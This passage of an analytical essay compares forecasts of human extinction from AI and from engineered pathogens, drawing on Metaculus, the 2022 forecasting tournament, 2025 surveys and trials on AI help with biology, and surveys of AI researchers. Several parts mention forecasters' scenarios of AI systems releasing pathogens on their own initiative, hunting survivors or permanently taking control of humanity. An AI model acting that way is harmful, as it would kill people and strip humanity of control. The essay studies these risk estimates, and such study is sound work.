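which is highest when *p* = *q*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. But if the event is human extinction, nobody will be there to lose points. The *q* ln *p* term drops out, and the rest is highest when *p* is as close to zero as the site allows.

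A Metaculus user made this argument, half-jokingly, in a comment on the question about extinction by 2100. An Effective Altruism Forum member quoted the comment, thought that some forecasters took such comments seriously, and advised readers to rely less on Metaculus for long-range questions. He accepted that other sources might have larger errors that are harder to see, but didn't find that decisive.

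Another member replied that the strategy makes little sense even for someone who cares about points. He gave Metaculus a 6% chance of still existing in 2100 and the user a 1% chance of being alive, and if both came true, a 15% chance that the user would still care:

0.06 × 0.01 × 0.15 ≈ 0.00009

or about one in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh a reward that remote. Somebody else thought the user's chance of being alive was higher, but a tenfold increase would still leave it at one in 1,000. The author of the reply conceded that the argument for dishonesty may have some force on questions with a nearer date. He was also reluctant to discuss it, since people who believe that others are gaming a forecast may feel freer to do it themselves.

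The reply is convincing about dishonesty, but if points awarded in 2100 are worth almost nothing, they also give users almost no reason to study the question or revise an old answer. The seven shares add up to 132%, which looks more like the result of people answering once and not returning than of people trying to cheat.

In the Ragnarök series, any bias towards low answers should be weakest in the opening question, because most people could survive the loss of a tenth of humanity and see their forecasts scored. It should be strongest in the questions about a 95% fall in population, because users are much more likely to survive and receive their points if the answer is "no". This bias would lower the estimates of near-extinction from both AI and biotechnology, but it wouldn't explain why the chance of a 95% fall is so much higher for AI, since the incentive is the same for both.

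On Manifold, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to remove the bias from a question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The market closes early and returns everyone's stakes, but traders can profit from price movements before then, so a bet on "yes" can pay off while everyone is still alive. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found this market at 13% and a conventional one on nearly the same question at 5%. The difference may show how much the usual incentive against betting on extinction lowers estimates. But Yudkowsky thinks extinction by AI is very likely, and people who agree with him may be more likely to find and trade on his question.

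## Separate forecasts for AI and for engineered pathogens in the 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected separate estimates for AI and for engineered pathogens in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear war. Like Metaculus, the institute couldn't reward anyone for correctly forecasting human extinction, so it paid participants mainly for other things.

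### Scoring and persuasion

The organisers said in their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would team superforecasters with specialists and have them write explanations meant to change other people's minds. According to Astral Codex Ten, participants could earn money for arguments that persuaded others and for correct forecasts of lesser events, such as a small pandemic.

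For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those with the closest guesses scored highest. This let the organisers score forecasts about 2100 straight away, but the method rewards knowing what other people think, and they may all be wrong. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

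People with high reciprocal scores also tended to give lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put extinction by AI at 0.088%, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

The institute handled engineered pathogens differently because its funders worried that debating extinction-level pathogens would produce dangerous information, much as Ord worried about printing his reasons. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants estimated these risks in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussing them or writing down their reasons. They did debate the risk of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the probability of this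 happening by 2100 at 4%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 10.25%.

### The ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk

Here are the median probabilities by 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The pathogen figures come from the survey after the tournament.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
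| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| **AI risk ÷ pathogen risk** | 2.7 | 4 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| **AI risk ÷ pathogen risk** | 38 | 3 |

The experts' ratio of 3 for extinction matches Ord's. The superforecasters' ratio is much closer to 48, the ratio in Metaculus's 2023 track-record-weighted forecasts for near-extinction.

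The experts' ratio of 3 compares forecasts about AI from about 30 AI experts with forecasts about engineered pathogens from seven biorisk experts. With seven respondents, the median is the fourth-highest answer. In reply to a reader's question, the institute said the biorisk experts were probably more worried than, for example, people attending a global health security conference, because it had recruited some of them through networks concerned with existential risk. Still, Williams reports that every group in the tournament thought biology less likely than AI to cause extinction.

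The superforecasters' ratio of 38 is also too high, because some people who forecast AI risk in the tournament didn't complete the later survey. Hadshar gives an AI extinction median of 0.225% for the superforecasters who did, which lowers the ratio to about 22. The same adjustment lowers the AI experts' figure to 2% and the ratio for experts to 2.

According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI in percentage points. In relative terms, they disagreed most about extinction by engineered pathogens, for which the biorisk experts' figure was 100 times the superforecasters'. For extinction by AI, the AI experts' figure was eight times the superforecasters'.

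Most of the hundredfold gap between superforecasters and biorisk experts on extinction from engineered pathogens comes from how likely they thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. They differed by less than a factor of four on the chance of the catastrophe itself. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast, as for the Oxford survey, gives a one in 80 chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction for superforecasters and one in three for biorisk experts. For AI, the figures are about one in six for superforecasters and one in four for AI experts. Like Metaculus users, the superforecasters may have thought that an AI system could hunt down survivors whom a pathogen would miss.

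The biorisk experts' median forecast was zero bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, whereas the superforecasters expected about 0.2. The experts' forecast is hard to reconcile with their high overall risk estimates, though they may have thought that most of the danger would come after 2050.

### Whether an AI-made pathogen counts twice

The institute asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The pathogen questions were about deaths from genetically engineered pathogens, so it doesn't matter who made the pathogen. On a plain reading, an extinction caused by a pathogen that an AI system designed and released would count under both the AI and the pathogen questions.

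Whether the AI forecasts include deaths from engineered pathogens depends on the meaning of "cause". For nuclear war, the organisers counted only events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons within the previous year. The Metaculus question about AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people has the same rule for AI, so the tournament's AI questions probably had it. An AI-initiated attack would easily meet this test. An AI-assisted attack would meet it only if the attackers would almost certainly have failed without AI. Because of the one-year limit, AI might not count as the cause if attackers used it to design a pathogen and released it three years later without further help. In all these cases, the deaths would still count under engineered pathogens.

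Some participants' written reasons show that they counted pathogens under AI. Hadshar quotes one team that mentioned a pathogen developed or released "either accidentally or intentionally by an AI". Another team listed the use of less advanced AI in "areas with existing catastrophic risks (war, nuclear material, pathogens)", which could put AI-assisted attacks under AI as well. If Williams is right that some biorisk experts also had releases by an AI system in mind, the pathogen totals include those releases too.

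Neither Hadshar nor Williams mentions any instruction to treat AI and engineered pathogens as mutually exclusive, though the question on natural disasters did exclude pathogens. The organisers asked for the total risk separately instead of adding up the causes. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to 0.47%, below the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. As with the Oxford survey, this doesn't rule out double-counting.

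If the superforecasters counted every extinction by an AI-made pathogen under both headings, the overlap could be at most 0.01 of the 0.38 percentage points they gave to AI, or one part in 38. They would then have had to believe that an AI system trying to cause extinction would hardly ever succeed with a pathogen, although several teams named pathogens as one possible means. It is at least as likely that many of them considered only human attackers when answering the pathogen question. Their 0.01% would then leave out AI-initiated attacks, and the total risk from engineered pathogens would be higher than that.

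For the experts, the overlap could be much larger, but nobody asked them what they had included. If AI systems started half of the extinctions that the biorisk experts had in mind, and the AI experts had also counted those cases, removing them from the pathogen figure would lower it to 0.5% and double the ratio to 6.

### Four months of argument

The discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, described "minimal convergence" of beliefs. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had materially changed the other's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

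They suggest that participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since they had little reason to fear being proved wrong about events decades away. As evidence, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern may not reflect bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it surpasses people would forecast in the same way. The same people also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run, which is harder to explain without bias.

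Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, blamed the tournament's format. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says the organisers spread the persuasion over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would surpass people. He noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with. Many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype, and he wasn't prepared to argue that it was underrated.

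The gap between superforecasters and biorisk experts on engineered pathogens widened between the two surveys, as the superforecasters' median probability of extinction fell about tenfold and the experts' rose slightly. Half of the 14 biorisk experts who answered the earlier survey didn't answer the later one, but Williams found the same changes among people who answered both. Participants hadn't debated these questions, so arguments about them can't explain the drop in the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters may have applied what they learned from other questions, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone.

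### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
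| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Astral Codex Ten had already reported in 2023 that GPT-4 apparently cost $63 million to train, while the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and most of them kept their views on the risks.

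Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. People who expected fast progress were therefore more accurate about AI but less accurate about carbon capture. Their record on AI doesn't prove that biotechnology will also advance faster than the superforecasters expected.

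The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether accuracy on the resolved questions correlated with estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results so far don't show whose estimates of extinction risk are more credible.

Participants stopped updating their tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final survey took place over the next few months, so some people may have seen ChatGPT before they gave their last answers on pathogens. But they had debated AI in the tournament before ChatGPT's release, and they had not seen the much more capable models that came later.

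Underestimating AI affects a pathogen forecast only if the forecaster thinks that AI changes the danger from pathogens. Suppose a superforecaster had given a 10% chance that AI would become a powerful aid to biologists and attackers early enough to matter this century. Suppose she also put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 3.5% if it did and 0.5% if it didn't. Her forecast would be

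0.1 × 3.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.8%

which matches the superforecasters' median. If the progress since 2022 raised her 10% to 50%, her forecast would become 2%, two and a half times as high. If she thought that AI would help defenders as much as attackers, it wouldn't change at all. One team did argue that AI might make countermeasures easier to develop, though producing them in quantity would still take time.

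Raising the superforecasters' extinction figure by the same factor would give 0.025%, still 40 times lower than the biorisk experts' 1%. Correcting the mistake about AI progress can't close that gap unless AI also makes a pathogen catastrophe much harder to survive.

Metaculus's weighted forecasts offer some evidence of how skilled forecasters reacted to the new models. The probability they gave to a biotechnology catastrophe fell while the probability of an AI catastrophe doubled, though some users may have moved AI-made pathogens from the biotechnology category to the AI one.

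After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely AI would be to cause extinction if people developed artificial general intelligence by 2070. The term meant AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as much. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Neither she nor Williams reports a matching question about pathogens, although in 2025 the institute asked experts how much AI raises the chance of a human-caused epidemic.

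## How far experts think AI raises the chance of a human-caused epidemic

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to estimate directly how much advances in AI would raise the danger from pathogens. (LLM stands for large language model.) The questions were about an epidemic far smaller than one that would end humanity, so the results cover only an early step towards an existential catastrophe.

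### The 2025 survey

TIME magazine reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The participants were 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only in biosecurity and 8 only in laboratory biology. The expert group is much larger than the seven biorisk experts who gave the tournament's pathogen figures, but people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than most biologists do.

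Survey respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. A death toll of 100,000 is about one person in 80,000 worldwide, whereas the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was one in ten.

Participants first gave an unconditional forecast, then forecasts for thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a particular capability in early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Another concerned long written answers to questions about biological threats.

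The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists. Several other AI capabilities raised the estimate by about as much. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but its summary doesn't give separate figures for them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and biorisk experts' estimates of the risk of extinction by engineered pathogens differed a hundredfold. The agreement in 2025 is some evidence that such groups disagree less about whether people will start an epidemic than about how bad one could get.

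Williams and colleagues also asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median forecast was then 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were in place. The first was for AI companies to protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules) and keep the most advanced models proprietary. The second was to require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

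On these figures, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or almost 90%. This probably overstates their effect on AI's contribution, because screening DNA orders would also stop some people who use no AI. If screening cut the 0.3% baseline to 0.2%, AI would still account for half of the remaining 0.4% risk. Governments had not put all of these safeguards in place. As of February 2026, no American law required the screening, according to Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

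### AI's share of the risk

The attributable share is the part of a risk that would disappear if one cause were removed. Using the medians for the virology test, it is

(1.5% − 0.3%) / 1.5% = 80%

If the experts are right, four out of five human-caused epidemics in a world with this AI capability would not have happened without it.

The 80% may be too low as a measure of everything AI contributes, because the 0.3% is not a forecast for a world without AI. It already includes some chance that AI would reach the capability. Suppose an expert gave that a 10% chance. Her forecast without the capability, *q*, would have to satisfy

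0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × *q* = 0.3%

which makes *q* about 0.17% and AI's share 89%. Medians need not fit such an equation exactly, but a forecaster who had thought the capability likely could not consistently have given 0.3% and 1.5%. Even with *q* at zero, she could have given it a chance of at most 20%.

Nearly all of this share comes from AI that helps people. The scenarios describe what AI can do for someone in a laboratory, and "human-caused epidemic" would be a poor description of an attack initiated by AI. The survey therefore measures AI-assisted attacks and perhaps accidents, and provides little information about AI systems that use a pathogen on their own initiative.

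### From one epidemic to the end of humanity's prospects

The survey's rates apply to 2028 alone. If they stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a hundred years would be

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

without the AI capability, and

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

with it. To compare this with Ord's one in thirty, one needs the chance, *c*, that a single epidemic of this kind leads to an existential catastrophe. One in thirty over a century is about 0.034% a year, so *c* would have to be 0.034% divided by the annual rate of epidemics.

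| Annual risk of an epidemic | At least one in a century | *c* needed to reach one in thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (baseline) | 26% | 11% |
| 0.4% (AI with safeguards) | 33% | 8.5% |
| 1.5% (AI matches the virologists) | 78% | 2.3% |

To match Ord's estimate, one epidemic in nine would have to end humanity's prospects at the baseline rate, or one in 44 at the higher rate. Both look very high for an event that may kill as few as 100,000 people, a toll that Covid exceeded many times over. Williams reported 2022 tournament medians that imply a chance of extinction between one in 80 and one in three, but only for events that kill at least a tenth of humanity. If *c*, the chance that an epidemic ends humanity's prospects, were one in 10,000, the guess that Millett and Snyder-Beattie made for a pandemic caused by laboratory research, the higher rate would give an existential risk of 0.015% a century,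 about 220 times lower than Ord's.

Williams and colleagues asked about only one threshold, so their survey gives no value for *c*. If they had also asked about a million, a hundred million and a billion deaths, the answers could have shown how fast the probability falls as the toll rises.

The fivefold rise in the epidemic forecast also doesn't justify multiplying Ord's figure by five, because the epidemics that AI adds might be more or less dangerous on average than the others. They might be less dangerous if AI mostly helps unskilled people recreate existing viruses. For example, if one in 1,000 of the baseline epidemics would end humanity's prospects, but only one in 10,000 of those that AI adds, the existential risk would rise by 40%, not 400%. If AI mostly helped skilled people design something worse than nature has produced, the existential risk could rise more than fivefold.

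### A test that AI passed early

Most participants expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. By April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the survey, ran SecureBio's tests. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached the capability on long written questions.

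TIME reported this as a sign that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year before. That follows only if the experts would have raised their estimates to 1.5% on hearing the result. A forecaster who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s, and is asked to imagine it passing by early 2026, may infer that AI has advanced unexpectedly fast in many other ways. Her 1.5% would include the danger from those advances. If she then learns that AI has passed this test and little else has changed, she has no reason to give as high an estimate.

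The institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had raised their forecasts. A later survey of a different panel suggests that they might not have. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, when the result on the virology test had been public for months. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event was defined slightly more broadly, to include outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage and, explicitly, accidental releases. The fivefold rise had not appeared, though some of the panel may not have known about the test.

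Half of the 77 baseline forecasts in the 2025 survey lay between 0.005% and 1% a year, a two-hundredfold range, far larger than any effect of AI in the survey. At 0.005% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century is 0.5%. A forecaster who held to that rate would put the century's risk of existential catastrophe from these epidemics far below one in thirty, even if she thought every such epidemic would cause one.

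### The randomised trial

Parry and colleagues ran their survey alongside an experiment, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, each worked alone on tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

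The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone did so (6.6%), and four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). The difference was not statistically significant, and forecasters had expected something else:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
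| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters in the 2025 survey had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, but here they overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. Both mistakes are consistent with AI knowing virology well and novices being unable to turn that knowledge into results. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers on the task that depended on exact sequences, and that the novices were ill-equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

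The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help. So few people succeeded that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and 73% if AI had tripled them. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6, and they consider effects above that range unlikely.

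The experiment also left out difficulties a real attacker would face. The laboratory was fully equipped, and participants did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, which made the work easier for both groups. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could work on the tasks only during the sessions, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

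*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. With AI, people with limited training in biology performed at or above the level of experts. Together, the two studies suggest that AI had made it much easier to know what to do, but had helped much less with doing it by hand.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of an epidemic in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

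The small change is reasonable if forecasters thought that novices contributed little to the risk. But they did consider the trial relevant. When asked to imagine that a repeat with newer models found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, they gave a median forecast of 0.7% for an epidemic. That result roughly doubled their forecast, and the attributable share in that scenario is 57%. They didn't expect the scenario soon, since their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

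### Other estimates of the added risk

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Righetti (2025) considered only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He estimated how many people could make such a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. He then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them to plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. AI therefore accounted for 85% of the higher probability, for which his 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. GovAI's online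 summary presents these medians as Righetti's own figures.

Righetti's results resemble those of the 2025 survey, but he co-authored both that survey and the trial. He defined his AI threshold as something that a randomised trial would find. In the trial, the completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than without it, so the models of mid-2025 had apparently not reached his threshold on similar tasks.

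The epidemics in his model fall far short of an existential catastrophe. He put the deaths from a successful epidemic between 100,000 and 10 million, with a central estimate of 2.5 million. The upper figure is about one person in 800 worldwide. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, his estimate of expected deaths rose to 50,000 a year. He did not estimate the chance of extinction or permanent collapse.

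In late 2025, researchers at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 4.6% a year, three times the 1.5% in the earlier 2025 survey, but it covers a much wider range of events. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. A costly cyberattack in which nobody died would qualify, so the figure can't be converted into a probability for epidemics.

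### Do attackers lack motive or skill?

Sceptics give two reasons to doubt that AI adds much. Few people want to cause an epidemic, and those who do cannot carry out the practical work. The two reasons affect the estimates differently. In a model like Righetti's, the yearly number of epidemics is roughly

people able to make a virus × share who try × share of attempts that cause an epidemic

If fewer people would try than he assumes, the risk falls by the same proportion with and without AI. Halving the proportion who try would reduce his estimates from 0.15% to 0.075% without AI and from 1.0% to 0.5% with it, and the share of the risk attributable to AI would still be 85%. That share would be smaller if AI increases the number of capable people by less than he supposes, as doubts about skill imply.

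Transformer notes that American universities award almost 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest such attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the magazine that people with the skills to make a biological weapon do not necessarily want to make one.

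Righetti's assumptions already allow for this. He supposes that, each year, about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus for an attack, and only a tenth as many science graduates. He counts about 150,000 of the former, so he expects

150,000 × 0.3 / 1,000,000 = 0.045

attempts a year from them, or one every 22 years. At that rate, the chance of no attempt in 25 years is about one in three. A quiet quarter of a century therefore can't refute his figure, and it can't confirm it either. The rate could be ten times lower and the record would look the same.

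Righetti's scenario is weaker on how motive changes as the group grows. In it, AI increases the number of people able to make a virus and evade the authorities from 89,000 to 981,000. He assumes that the newcomers are less likely to try than the specialists, but also that AI doubles the share of graduates who try. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that potentially many ill-intentioned people of average ability have so far lacked only the means. If so, the behaviour of people with doctorates is a poor guide to how they would behave.

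Direct evidence about motive is scarce. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases don't establish that the users intended to cause an epidemic, because a researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve would also have a reason to hide their location.

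The argument about skill rests on the laboratory trial and earlier studies of planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, with 45 participants of varied expertise. Teams with AI and the internet did not write significantly better attack plans than teams with the internet alone. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (August 2026) reports that work with AI-designed viruses still takes a lot of manual labour, which is a barrier to turning them into weapons.

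These studies mostly test people with little training or teams planning on paper, but the main danger may come from people with more expertise. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. In exercises where experts tried to get dangerous help from AI companies' models, the models tended to speed up experts and confuse beginners. The trial can't show how much AI would help a trained attacker, because she would have no trouble with the tasks that nearly everyone in it failed.

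AI companies are unsure about this too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with its "ASL-3" protections, a set of precautions against misuse, and judged that the model did not need the next, stricter level. But it said it did not know how help measured in tests translates into real-world help, and that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be, partly because governments restrict the information.

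The later survey also counted accidents as human-caused, and accidents require no motive. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the American response to Covid and has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, told Axios that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. A former senior health official told Axios that more laboratories now do risky research, and that AI lets people with limited experience attempt experiments with a better chance of success. More experiments by less experienced people could mean more accidents. None of the published medians separates accidents from attacks, so a reader who doubts that AI will assist terrorists cannot tell how much of the 0.3% or the 1.5% to subtract.

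## AI extinction estimates that leave the means open

Williams, Righetti and their colleagues asked how much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic. Most published probabilities of catastrophe from AI, by contrast, don't specify how people would be killed or lose power, so AI-made pandemics could account for nearly all of such a probability or hardly any of it.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known surveys on the subject. The *FAQ* on its methods lists four, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and described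 the cause differently to random groups of respondents.

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The outcome respondents were asked about includes futures in which AI systems permanently take control and nobody dies. Pathogens therefore couldn't account for the whole probability unless respondents thought such futures had a negligible chance of happening. Newspapers tended to leave out this part of the question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

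Subtracting the control figure in the table from the general one does not give a usable estimate of the risk from other causes, such as misuse, which includes AI-assisted attacks. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity, so the general figure should be at least as high as the control figure. But the subtraction gives 5% − 10% = −5% for the medians and −3.2% for the means. Different people answered the two questions, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the gap in the means is about 2.7 times its standard error and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Respondents probably found a catastrophe easier to believe in when the question named a mechanism, which is the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom suspected in 2008.

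Grace and colleagues warn that the way a question is asked can affect the answer, citing a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question format. In Grace and colleagues' own survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, though they consider that typical for a large survey of experts.

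The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a nearly identical question from the audience of an event at Harvard. Their median answer fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. People who go to a talk on AI and extinction are not typical respondents, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

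AI Impacts collected responses to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports a final sample of 1,580 researchers and a response rate of 10%. The median answer to the general question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was, as the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents move to 10% or above. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, 51% did across all three versions combined. The earlier surveys also show little movement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020)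 reports that the 2016 respondents gave a median of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. The median was also 5% in 2023.

The 2024 answers also predate the most capable models of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its sample.

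### Engineered viruses as a separate worry

Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, but did not ask for the probability of engineered viruses. Of the 1,345 people who answered, 73% thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was right for AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, with engineered viruses as the example. Only the spread of false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) scored higher. In the 2024 survey, the share for the viruses item was still about 70%, according to Portfolio, while 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.

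More AI researchers worry about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goals, but they may not think misuse is more likely to cause human extinction. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent may call a scenario concerning because it is disastrous or because it is likely, and that the answers don't reveal which. Someone who expects several attacks that each kill a thousand people could reasonably choose "extreme" concern and still put the probability of extinction from such an attack near zero.

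Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models and also made each choose the most likely primary cause from four categories. The median model gave a probability of 10%. Loss of control over AI received 88% of the answers on cause, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe AI 10%, and failures inside organisations 1%. Malicious use, for which Kauk's first example was AI-enabled bioterrorism, received a share that rounds to zero.

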